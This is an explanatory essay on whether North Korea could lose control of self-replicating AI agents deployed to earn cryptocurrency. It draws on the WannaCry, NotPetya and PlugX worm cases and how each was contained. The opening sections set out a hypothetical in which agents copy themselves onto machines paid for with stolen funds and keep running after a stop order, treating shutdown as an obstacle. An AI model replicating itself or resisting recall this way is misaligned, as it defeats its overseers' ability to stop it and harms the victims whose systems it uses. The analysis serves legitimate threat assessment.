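# Could North Korea lose control of its own AI agents, and who would contain them?

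## The question, and why it is asked about North Korea

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), earns much of its foreign currency by stealing cryptocurrency and placing programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names. Its operatives already use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of both. If North Korea went further and let AI agents earn the money themselves, it might no longer be able to stop them.

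In this scenario, a North Korean unit that is under sanctions and short of money releases a few dozen agents, instructed to earn cryptocurrency and send it home. The unit gives them weak safeguards because safeguards take time and reduce earnings. When defenders shut down a machine, the agents keep going because they have set up working copies of themselves on other machines, some of which they pay for with the money they earn. Months later the unit orders them to stop, but some copies keep running. No public evidence shows that North Korea has released a self-replicating agent of this kind. The closest precedent in its record is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which did not use a language model.

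An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a cryptocurrency wallet, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Its operator is the person, group or state that deploys it and means to direct it. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a human taking each step. A conventional worm has a fixed set of methods and stops spreading once defenders close the security holes it uses, whereas an agent can look for others. Self-replication is harder for an agent, though, because it must set up the model, the software around it and its instructions on a new machine, and a large model runs only on expensive hardware.

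Operators send orders to deployed malware through servers and channels that security specialists call command and control. Defenders attack these channels because much malware does little without new orders. An AI agent needs fewer orders, so cutting its channel might leave it running and remove the operator's only way to reach it.

A kill switch is any mechanism that stops deployed code from running or spreading, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. When an agent depends on a model that a company hosts, the company can use account closure as a kill switch. It has no kill switch for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them.

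### Four situations that look alike

People say that malware is "out of control" in four different situations. Strictly, loss of control means that the operator can no longer direct, change or stop what it deployed. Only two of the four situations meet that definition: the operator has no way to recall the malware, or the malware resists being recalled.

Code can spread further than its operator intended. For example, an agent sent to target cryptocurrency firms in one country might end up in a hospital's payroll system in another. The harm may be great, but the operator has not lost control if it can still send the agents orders and they carry them out.

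An operator may have no way to recall its code, perhaps because it never built one or because it lost it when police seized a server. This is loss of control, however simple the code. Robert Morris, the graduate student who released one of the first internet worms in 1988, was in this position. His program had no recall command, spread far faster than he had planned, and reached roughly a tenth of the computers then online. Other people may still be able to stop code that its operator can't, as system administrators did when they cleared the worm from their machines.

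An operator may also be able to recall its agents but choose not to, because money is still coming in or because the order would reveal who was behind the theft. That operator has not lost control, since it can reverse its choice. The victims would notice no difference, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the operator was unable or unwilling to recall the agents, since Pyongyang could stay silent in either case.

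Finally, the agents may receive a stop order and keep running, even without malice. An agent instructed to keep earning money may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. It may also reject the order as a fake. An operator that expects defenders to forge stop orders will want its agents to check where orders come from, and an agent that checks too strictly will ignore real orders too. AI agents add this form of lost control because, unlike a conventional worm, they have goals that can conflict with an order.

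Self-replication also means that an operator can lose control of some copies of an agent but not others. If ten copies out of a hundred disobey, those ten may be enough to replace the other ninety.

### What sanctions have to do with it

The UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea after the country's two nuclear tests in 2016. The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions, described them in its *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts* (2017) as the "most comprehensive and targeted sanctions regime in United Nations history". That December, according to the United Nations, the Council banned North Korean exports of food, machinery, electrical equipment, wood and ships, and authorised states to seize vessels in their waters that carried contraband. The same resolution required states to send home North Koreans who were earning money on their territory.

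Theft filled some of the gap. The fullest public account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven states that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. It dates the turn to cryptocurrency to around 2017 and attributes it to a worsening economy under tighter sanctions and to the cryptocurrency industry's fast growth and immature security. North Korean hackers had already stolen large sums from banks, including $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016. The Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service, then formed a specialised team to steal cryptocurrency.

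North Korea's use of fraudulent remote work has also grown. Programmers apply for jobs with forged identities, accomplices receive the company laptops, and the programmers operate them remotely. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, written by two South Korean government-funded researchers and published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, puts the proceeds at between $350 million and $800 million a year as of 2024. The workers send most of their pay to the state, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026).

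Estimates of how much the state depends on cybercrime vary. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* quotes the UN panel, which relied on an unnamed member state, as saying that malicious cyber activity produces about 50 percent of the country's foreign currency income. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes about a third of the 2024 total to cryptocurrency heists. The two figures cover different activities and periods, and the monitoring team values the coins at the time of theft, before any losses in laundering.

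The same team reports that North Korea sold Russia weapons worth billions of dollars, and that these sales and the heists together probably brought in more foreign currency in 2024 than the country had earned before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Desperation under sanctions is a good explanation for why the theft began, but a weaker one for why it keeps growing now that Pyongyang has another large source of income.

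### How much North Korea steals

The most widely quoted yearly totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* gives the Chainalysis figure for 2022. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the figures for 2023 and 2024 in one report and the total for 2025 in *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*.

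| Year | Chainalysis | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | no figure |
| 2023 | $660.5 million | no figure |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | at least $1.19 billion |
| 2025 | at least $2.02 billion | at least $1.65 billion, January to September |

For a sense of scale, OCCRP cites an estimate of about $18 billion for North Korea's entire economic output in 2019.

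The monitoring team counts only thefts that it can attribute with high certainty, which helps explain its lower number for 2024. The estimates for 2025 are close. *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) relays an American statement that North Korea took another $400 million in the three months after the team reported, bringing the year's total above $2 billion. The estimate from Elliptic, a competitor of Chainalysis, had already passed $2 billion by the end of September.

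These figures are estimates, because investigators can see coins move on a public ledger but have to infer who moved them. Security Boulevard's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024* (2024) reports that Chainalysis first put the 2023 thefts at $1 billion, then cut the figure by a third after concluding that other hackers had probably carried out some of the larger ones. Elliptic concedes in SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $2 Billion in Cryptocurrency in 2025* that attribution is "not an exact science".

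Running totals are even less reliable. The Record reports that Chainalysis's $6.75 billion total covers the years since 2022, while Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* reports that it covers a decade. Chainalysis's yearly figures from 2022 onward add up to only about $5.7 billion, so the longer period is more likely.

The 2025 total also came largely from one theft. In February, hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, after compromising a software developer's laptop at an outside supplier. Without that theft, 2025 would have been a poor year. Asia Times reports Chainalysis's assessment that North Korea attacked far less often in 2025 than before but stole 51 percent more. Heist income thus comes from a few operations that people prepare carefully. The remote-work scheme, by contrast, collects many small wages from many employers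 and seems much better suited to large numbers of AI agents.

### Would the regime be careless with its own agents?

One reason to expect carelessness is that North Korea has little left to lose from further sanctions. In 2017 the law firm Steptoe already saw few measures left to impose, though it was considering trade and finance, not hacking. North Korea's remote workers have since repeatedly adopted new disguises right after a round of sanctions, CSIS notes, and American prosecutions and designations have had limited effect. Enforcement weakened further in 2024, when the UN panel monitoring the sanctions closed after a Russian veto. The government might reasonably conclude that an escaped agent would only add a few more names to a sanctions list.

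That reasoning holds for Washington and its allies but is weaker for Beijing. North Korea can buy little with stolen cryptocurrency until somebody exchanges it for ordinary money, and it relies heavily on Chinese traders for that. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that it had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder funds. Agents loose in Chinese networks could put those channels at risk, which another UN resolution would not do. The reasoning is also weaker for Russia, which now buys North Korean weapons.

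North Korea's appetite for risk is another reason the question is asked about it. The monitoring team describes the DPRK as "an aggressive and highly risk-acceptant threat actor", and attributes this to the leadership's strong reliance on its cyber programme, not to sanctions. In 2021 and 2022, a North Korean group used ransomware to extort five American hospitals and medical providers. These attacks are evidence of indifference to victims, but much weaker evidence of indifference to losing control of the software, since an extortionist needs software that follows instructions.

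Working habits may matter more. *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, published by 38 North, a website specializing in the country, describes operators who prefer cheap tools with a large effect, put speed first, and use open-source projects with minimal changes. If they treat agents the same way, a unit could combine an open-weight model with somebody else's agent software and deploy them without testing whether a stop order works. This is a guess from past practice, but ordinary haste in the lower ranks would be enough to cause it, even if the leadership were not reckless.

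The same dependence on stolen money also gives North Korea good reason to keep its agents under control. The regime gets between a third and a half of its foreign currency from hacking. An agent that spent its takings on its own computing power would send no money home. It could also ruin a theft that human hackers had spent months preparing by setting off alarms at the exchange, or expose a few false identities and get a whole team of programmers fired. The state takes most of its programmers' wages, so it seems unlikely to be relaxed about losing control of agents that earn money for it.

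The chain of command gives this argument some support. The monitoring team assesses that Kim Jong Un probably keeps a direct line to the Reconnaissance General Bureau for significant operations, and to individual hacking units where necessary. 38 North also lists maintaining control among the uses that Pyongyang sees for AI. But the monitoring team describes cyber units spread over military, party and state bodies, with lines of authority that sometimes overlap. A leader can supervise an operation like the Bybit theft, but seems less likely to be able to supervise every small team that wants to automate its share of the remote work. A small team under pressure to bring in money might accept a risk that the leadership would refuse.

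The income argument seems strong for large heists and weaker for cheap, numerous earners. It also applies more to some kinds of control than to others. Pyongyang has a strong reason to keep control of the wallets. It has much less reason to fund a reliable way of stopping agents that still send money home, because a stop order earns nothing and most of the damage from lacking one would fall on foreigners. Even a leadership that wanted this ability would have to build a method that worked on every copy, including copies on machines it didn't know about.

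## WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry is the nearest precedent for North Korea losing control of its own AI agents. It demanded a ransom on each computer it infected, and it spread to places nobody had chosen as targets. The American and British governments attribute it to North Korea, which denies involvement. It began spreading on 12 May 2017, and that afternoon a British researcher stopped most of the damage by registering a web address, though he did not realize the effect at first.

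### How the worm worked

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It spread as a worm using EternalBlue, attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It works without a password and without the victim clicking on anything.

The flaw was public by the time of the attack. The FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) gives the sequence in *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement against an alleged member of the group behind WannaCry. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, though not for systems it no longer supported, such as Windows XP. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 9 May the security company RiskSense put a reconstructed version online for specialists who test their clients' defences.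 The worm appeared three days later, and researchers at BAE Systems concluded that it probably contained some of RiskSense's code.

On each new machine, the program first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If the address answered, the program quit; otherwise, it began encrypting files and spreading.

According to Shields, the worm tried every address on the local network and also picked internet addresses at random, trying nearby addresses whenever one replied. When it found an unpatched machine, it installed a copy of itself, which did the same. The exploit often failed. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, an account by the security company that employed the British researcher, reports that the worm stopped trying a machine after five attempts and stopped scanning after 24 hours unless the infected computer restarted.

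Victims saw a window demanding several hundred dollars in Bitcoin, but the attackers had little means of decrypting files for those who paid. Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that the attackers can see who has paid, but WannaCry used three addresses for everybody. The program could decrypt files if it received the right key, but nothing automatically linked a payment to a key. The few victims who reportedly recovered their files had to contact the attackers and prove that they had paid.

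### The first day

Cisco's security research arm, Talos, dates the first requests for the unregistered address to 07:24 UTC (8:24 am in Britain). They could have come from early victims or from the makers' own test machines. Marcus Hutchins, who registered the address and blogs as MalwareTech, came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm to find reports of hospitals under attack across the country, according to his post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He does not say exactly when he registered the address, but it was before 6:23 pm. The hospital times in the table come from *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack by Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office.

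| British time, 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:24 am | First recorded requests for the address |
| Shortly before 10 am | Cisco Talos's decoy computers pick up a rise in scanning |
| Late morning | The first hospital trusts report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team learns of the attack |
| Between 2:30 pm and 6:23 pm | Hutchins registers the address |
| 4 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
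| 6:45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

The worm therefore ran unhindered for six to ten hours. Someone outside the health service stopped the encryption before the service had settled who was in charge.

Estimates of WannaCry's reach differ because they count different things. The National Audit Office gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and the British Foreign Office gives 300,000 in 150. Kryptos Logic could count more directly because every infected machine that checked the address now contacted its server. In two weeks it recorded about 727,000 IP addresses, many of them shared by several computers. The company estimated that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before Hutchins registered the address, and that it infected another two to three million afterwards without encrypting their files.

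### What it cost and what it earned

The best official record of harm comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts were not infected but had disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution before any central advice arrived. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, estimated the total at more than 19,000, and found at least 139 patients whose urgent referrals for possible cancer had been cancelled. No NHS organisation reported physical harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom.

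Most of this was avoidable. NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the Microsoft patch that closed WannaCry's only way in. The National Audit Office found that most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had existed for two months, and that a minority ran the obsolete Windows XP. When Kryptos Logic attacked XP machines over a test network, the machines crashed instead of becoming infected.

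By early August about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total, according to Shields. The damage is much harder to price, and the NHS never calculated its own bill. The only overall figure from an official comes from Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, who wrote in a newspaper article that the attack "cost billions". Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017) quotes the article. His figure is imprecise and unaudited, but even $1 billion in damage would be about 7,000 times what the attackers collected.

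WannaCry made little money by North Korea's standards. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank a year earlier had brought in more than 500 times as much from a single victim. A worm that attacks indiscriminately was a poor way to raise money, which gives some support to the argument that a state that relies on stolen money has good reason to keep tight control of its tools.

### Did it escape?

Jake Williams, a malware analyst who founded Rendition InfoSec, says he is "100 percent sure" that WannaCry was never intended for release. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he argues that the developers were still working on what he calls "version 0.0" when it got from an unpatched test machine onto the public internet. He points to the poor quality of the code. Three shared Bitcoin addresses made it nearly impossible to tell who had paid, which he calls "amateur hour". The web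 address check was just as crude, because any successful reply would stop the program. A careful author would have required a cryptographic response that only the program's owner could give, as North Korean hackers had done in earlier malware.

The program's history weakens the first half of that argument. Symantec, an antivirus company, traced WannaCry back to 10 February 2017, when hackers used it against a single organisation and infected more than 100 computers within two minutes. From late March they used a new version against at least five more organisations. These early versions spread with stolen passwords inside networks the hackers had already entered, and relied on a small number of Bitcoin wallets for payment. Because the group had already used this primitive payment system for real extortion, its use again in May is poor evidence that the software was still in testing.

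Between April and May, somebody changed WannaCry to spread through EternalBlue instead of stolen passwords. That work was deliberate, so WannaCry didn't become a worm by mistake. Its release could still have been an accident, because the team that built it may have lost control of it during a test.

The timing fits an accident reasonably well. Shields found that someone using a North Korean internet address visited a RiskSense researcher's blog, which had covered the exploit, on 10, 11 and 12 May. If the team took RiskSense's code from the version published on 9 May, it had at most three days to build that code into the worm and test it. But the team could also have finished quickly and released the worm without testing it properly. The ransom note also looks like the work of people who were in a hurry or content to reuse what they had. Its metadata showed 156 minutes of editing for the previous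 version and four for the May version.

In the spring attacks, on at least one victim's network, the hackers copied WannaCry under a file name that Windows would not run and changed the name when they were ready. Symantec thinks this was probably a precaution against starting it too early. That would suggest the hackers were not careless and knew ransomware could go off prematurely, though renaming a file would be little protection once they were testing software that started itself on other machines.

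Bossert gave a different explanation at a White House briefing (2017). He said that the attack "was meant to cause havoc and destruction" and that money was a side benefit, because a competent extortionist would have unlocked the computers of people who paid. On the same day a British minister, Lord Ahmad, said that the attack showed North Korea using its cyber programme to get round sanctions, which implies that money was the main aim. The two governments therefore gave different motives, although they agreed on the culprit. The broken payment system doesn't show which motive is right, because it is consistent with a worm that was unfinished, rushed, or made by people who did not care about being paid.

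WannaCry certainly spread uncontrolled, because it chose internet targets at random and its makers could not steer it. It hit Russia and China badly, according to Bossert, although North Korea had strong reasons not to antagonise either. An accidental release is possible but unproven, and Williams is more certain than his evidence justifies. A hasty deliberate release explains the evidence at least as well. Whether the makers failed to isolate a test machine or launched the worm without considering how to recall it, they let it onto the internet with no reliable way to command it.

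### An off switch, or a trick that backfired

Experts still disagree about why the program checked the address. Hutchins believes it was a clumsy attempt to hide from analysts. Researchers study malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that often answers every web request, including requests for addresses that do not exist. A program can therefore contact an unregistered address and treat any reply as a sign that it is in a sandbox. The malware Necurs does this with five random addresses and quits if they all lead to the same place. WannaCry used one fixed address, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it received a reply and quit, as it would have in a sandbox.

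The other theory is that the makers wanted an emergency stop in case the worm spread too far. Williams thinks that was sensible, so he is surprised that they left it unprotected. Martijn Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither theory satisfactory. Security researchers routinely register the odd addresses that malware contacts, so the makers should have expected somebody to register this one quickly, and better methods existed for either purpose. The sandbox theory at least has a precedent in Necurs, but nobody outside the group knows what the makers intended.

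The purpose of the check matters for judging how much control the operators had. Whoever wrote it knew that a reply from the domain would make the program quit. For at least six hours on 12 May, they could have stopped most new infections from doing harm by registering the domain for a few dollars, but they did not. If they built the check as an off switch, they were either unwilling to use it or not paying attention. If they built it to fool analysts, they may not have realised that it could stop the worm everywhere, just as Hutchins did not realise it at first.

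After Hutchins registered the address, the attackers could restart the attack only by knocking his server offline or releasing a new version of the worm.

### Who contained it

Hutchins's role was less accidental than the title of his blog post suggests. He tracked networks of infected computers for a living, and in the previous year he had registered several thousand addresses that malware used. He pointed each one at a sinkhole, a server that counts the infected machines contacting it and helps investigators warn their owners. When a friend sent him a sample of WannaCry, he saw it contact an unregistered address and bought the address, as he routinely did.

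A colleague then examined the code and alarmed Hutchins by telling him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted that registering it had stopped the encryption, so Hutchins tested the program himself. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection. Hutchins jumped around the room with excitement because the test confirmed that Huss was right.

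The sinkhole then had to stay online, because copies of WannaCry that got no reply would start encrypting again. His employer, the private firm Kryptos Logic, had to keep it running. The company describes repeated attempts to knock the server out with floods of traffic, the first from a network of hijacked devices called Mirai. It kept the server online through the critical first 48 hours, and Amazon and Cloudflare later supplied extra capacity for free.

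After the outbreak began, Microsoft broke with its usual policy and issued patches for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported. The patches were the lasting remedy because they kept the worm out of a machine, while Hutchins's address only made the worm quit once it was inside.

Governments mainly passed on information and organised repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made sure that nobody mistook the sinkhole for a criminal server, and helped warn British victims. The FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, helped reach victims elsewhere. The US Department of Homeland Security had more than 30 companies on conference calls by nine that evening and issued a public technical alert. England's health service had a plan for a cyber attack but had never rehearsed it locally. Trusts reported the attack to anyone they could think of,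 including the police, and staff who had lost their email coordinated over WhatsApp. By Sunday evening 44 percent of general practices had installed the necessary patches.

Bossert credited preparation and partnership with industry for sparing the United States the worst, but conceded of Hutchins's discovery that "we got lucky".

There is no public evidence that North Korea did anything to stop the worm. Within two weeks Kryptos Logic judged that its authors had "all but abandoned the attack". The group had lost control of the worm but still controlled its Bitcoin wallets, and it later came back for the money. Shields reports that on 3 August somebody emptied the three Bitcoin addresses, sent the coins through exchanges and converted them into Monero, a different cryptocurrency.

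### What carried on afterwards

New versions appeared within two days. One contacted a different address, which the researcher Matt Suiche (2017) registered on 14 May. He soon counted about 10,000 machines in 76 countries that the registration had stopped from spreading this variant. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered another address on 15 May and saw about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic doubted that these variants came from the original makers. It thought somebody with basic skills had opened the finished program and typed in a new address.

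The same person could have removed the check altogether. Hutchins and Kryptos Logic both pointed this out at the time, and Kryptos Logic concluded that whoever made the variants must have expected researchers to find the new addresses. The check could also fail even if nobody altered the program. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the original address because they associated it with malware. On their networks, the worm would have received no reply and gone on to encrypt files.

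Where the check worked, a machine infected after 12 May usually showed no symptoms, so its owner had little reason to patch it. Kryptos Logic followed one organisation that had no infections for the first few days and a single one on 18 May. A week later, its network had sent the sinkhole close to 150,000 requests, from which Kryptos Logic estimated that at least 15,000 machines were infected. If the address had stopped answering, the organisation could have suffered as badly as the worst-hit victims of the first day.

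The National Audit Office reports that health officials in England found another 92 organisations contacting the address between 15 May and mid-September, though some may have been doing so as part of their own security checks. Containment had taken less than a day, but eradication was still incomplete after four months, even though the worm had only one method of entry and a free patch was available. Many machines also remained vulnerable to other attackers, and the NotPetya worm used the same exploit in June.

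### The case against North Korea

Shields argues that the same people wrote all the versions of WannaCry, because the programs were nearly identical and the source code of the early ones had never been public. The ransoms from the spring and May versions were also converted to Monero through some of the same exchanges, using the same uncommon version of a web browser.

The earliest version of WannaCry disguised its messages as ordinary secure web traffic, using a table of encryption settings that investigators had also found in malware from the 2014 Sony Pictures hack and from intrusions at banks. Security companies call the group behind those attacks Lazarus. Lazarus had already used servers that later controlled the spring versions, and somebody had connected to one of them from a North Korean internet address in 2016.

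Not everyone was convinced at first. Kryptos Logic, looking only at the shared code, noted that an outsider could have copied the technique. Ten days after the outbreak, Symantec published the links between WannaCry and Lazarus's servers and tools, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Claims Further Lazarus Links but Critics Disagree* reported that some critics still thought the attribution premature. In 2018 Shields added records that tie some of those servers to email accounts the hackers used and to a North Korean internet address. These records are much harder for an imitator to fake, and together with the earlier findings they make a strong case that Lazarus wrote WannaCry.

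In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at Chosun Expo, which American prosecutors describe as a front company for the North Korean government. The complaint connects him to the group through his employer and through email accounts linked to the ones the hackers used. The complaint only had to show probable cause, and its allegations have not been tested at trial.

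It is even less clear who gave the order. In December 2017 the United States said that the North Korean government had directed the attack, and Britain's NCSC assessed it as "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan also blamed North Korea. Bossert said that the American finding rested partly on classified information. When a reporter asked whether North Korea might have outsourced such operations, he replied that everything in the country happens at the direction of its leadership. That is a general belief about North Korea, and it is hard to reconcile with the overlapping lines of authority that sanctions monitors have since described. Symantec, using only technical evidence, linked the attack to Lazarus but not to the government, and thought that it looked more like ordinary crime than a state campaign. If a small team released the worm too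 early or let it escape during testing, the leadership may not have approved anything that happened on 12 May.

Britain later imposed sanctions on Chosun Expo for supporting the attack, according to the NCSC (2021), but publicly blaming a state does not establish that it is legally responsible.

North Korea has denied the US accusations. Its foreign ministry called them "absurd" and a "grave political provocation", according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017). The Washington Times (2018) reported that a ministry official called Park "a non-existent entity" after the United States charged him. These denials would have made it awkward for Pyongyang to help with the clean-up, because handing over decryption keys or explaining how the worm worked would have amounted to a confession.

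## NotPetya and PlugX: state-linked worms that outran or outlived their operators

Six weeks after WannaCry, a second worm, NotPetya, spread through company networks around the world and did enormous damage. The British and American governments attribute it to the Russian military, which seems to have released it knowing that it would be hard to contain. Chinese state-backed hackers lost control of a version of their spying tool, PlugX, more gradually. It kept copying itself between USB drives and computers after they stopped running the server that sent it commands, and French and American authorities later deleted some of the remaining copies.

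### How NotPetya spread

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to send invoices and tax data to the government. Before mid-April 2017, they broke into its maker's update system and hid a back door in the updates, which customers' computers installed automatically. The attackers could then study each company's network and run commands on it, while their traffic looked like routine checks for new versions. This account comes from an internal investigation by Merck, an American drug company that did business in Ukraine. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, quotes the investigation in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023).

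On 27 June the attackers sent NotPetya by the same route. It encrypted data, left computers unusable and displayed a ransom demand. It also spread as a worm, partly using the exploit that WannaCry had used. At Merck, it reached about 10,000 computers within ninety seconds of the first infection, and eventually more than 40,000. Because multinational companies have internal networks that cross borders, the worm spread from Ukrainian offices to at least 64 countries.

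CyberScoop reports estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost as high as $10 billion, a figure about as rough as the "billions" that Bossert attached to WannaCry. In 2020 the Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers, and its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of the three, Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

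### Lost control, or accepted damage?

NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the steelmaker Evraz, the large lender Home Credit and Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. Russian officers had no obvious reason to want that, so the worm probably spread further than they intended.

The operators had every reason to expect the wider spread, though. They had been inside the update system for at least ten weeks and could see whose networks they had entered. WannaCry had just shown how far a worm with this exploit could travel. They could also send commands to individual companies, so they could have tried to destroy data at chosen Ukrainian targets without releasing a worm. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* lists Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets and attributes the wider spread to the worm's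 "indiscriminate design" and "reckless release", terms that imply the operators accepted a risk.

The attackers accepted the damage in advance, but no public evidence shows that they could recall the worm, so by the strict definition they lost control of it when they released it. A recall order would have done little anyway, because the worm infected 10,000 machines in a minute and a half. The attackers also had little need for one, because they wanted to disrupt rather than earn money.

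Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, also spread to computers in several countries that were not its target. But its makers had programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012, with no further command needed.

### Who paid for NotPetya

Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to Zywave, a company that supplies data to insurers. Prosecutors counted a smaller total for their three victims combined, one of which was a large American drug manufacturer, almost certainly Merck. They must have used a narrower definition of loss.

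The company had "all risks" property insurance that covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers that later fought the appeal refused to pay. Their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and a consultant had told them that Russia was very likely behind the attack. They argued that "hostile" covered anything a state did out of ill will.

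In May 2023, the appeal judges sided with Merck. Some insurers had already settled, leaving just under $700 million in dispute. The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software did not qualify, whoever had ordered it. They declined to say which cyberattacks would qualify. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before a hearing in the state's Supreme Court, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case with Zurich in 2022.

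Merck therefore spent more than six years recovering money from its insurers, and Russia was not a party to the case. The ruling also depended on old policy wording, which insurers can rewrite. If a hospital lost its records to North Korean agents, stronger evidence against Pyongyang might make its insurer fight the claim harder.

### A spying tool that travels on USB drives

PlugX lets a remote operator browse, copy and delete files on someone else's computer. Several Chinese hacking groups have used versions of it. The Justice Department attributes the version that became a worm to Mustang Panda, and says the Chinese government paid the group to develop it. The group has also broken into the networks of European governments, shipping companies and Chinese dissidents abroad.

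*Unplugging PlugX* (2024), by Aimé and Meslay of the French security company Sekoia, explains how this version spreads. A user opens an infected USB drive and clicks on a disguised shortcut, which starts a legitimate program. That program loads a malicious file stored beside it, which decrypts and runs PlugX. PlugX then opens a hidden folder containing the user's own files, so nothing seems wrong. Meanwhile, it copies itself to the computer, sets itself to start with Windows, and infects any other USB drive that people plug in.

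The hackers used this method to reach computers kept off the internet for security. On such a machine, PlugX copied certain files into a hidden folder on the drive, so the files left with whoever next carried the drive elsewhere. Nobody can send orders to an offline computer, so the worm had to spread without them. That was useful for spying, but it also meant that the worm would keep spreading if the orders stopped for good.

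The PlugX worm's program file dates from July 2020. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes an outbreak in Papua New Guinea in August 2022, followed by others in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Aimé and Meslay considered whether the pattern matched Chinese investments in ports and railways, but a match would be weak evidence because China invests almost everywhere and the worm had had years to spread. They could not establish its original purpose or how many countries the hackers first released it in.

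### A botnet for seven dollars

Every copy of this variant contacted the same IP address for instructions. When Aimé and Meslay checked it on the morning of 21 September 2023, nothing answered. They acquired the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole there, which was soon receiving about a thousand requests a second.

Over six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole. That figure overstates the number of infected computers because many internet providers regularly change customers' addresses, although, as with WannaCry, several computers may share one. The daily count of 90,000 to 100,000 addresses is a better guide to the worm's size. Aimé and Meslay call it "essentially a small botnet", or network of hijacked computers. The Record reports that on a single day, about fifteen countries accounted for more than 80 percent of infections, with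 Nigeria, India and Iran at the top.

The hackers had lost control of all these machines even though every copy of the worm worked as programmed. They had stopped running the only server that could send the copies commands, and nobody outside the group knows whether they did so on purpose. Until Sekoia took over the server's address, they could probably have got it back as cheaply as Sekoia did. A North Korean unit could lose its agents in the same way, by missing a server payment or reassigning the only person who knew the password. Agents with a standing instruction to earn money could then keep trying to do so, whereas the abandoned worm only copied itself.

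Somebody else could also take over the computers the hackers had left infected. PlugX encrypts its messages with a two-part key. Every copy contains the first part, which the researchers extracted, and the server supplies the second, which they could now choose. The malware never checks that the server belongs to its makers. Sekoia warned in SecurityWeek that anyone who took over the server could "send arbitrary commands" to the infected machines. A criminal gang could have spent the same $7 and gained control of tens of thousands of computers, some of them perhaps in government offices.

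### Why Sekoia did not delete it

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the worm. The simpler one used PlugX's self-delete command, which the hackers had built in, presumably to erase their traces. The server could trigger it with a single reply that worked on every computer. But this cleaned only the computer, so an infected USB drive could reinfect it straight away.

The other method was to send a small program of their own, which took six replies. It removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time, and moved the user's files back to their original location. Aimé and Meslay considered it very intrusive, because it rearranged folders on a stranger's drive and deleted the files that PlugX had collected there. The program also didn't stay on the computer, so it couldn't clean drives plugged in later.

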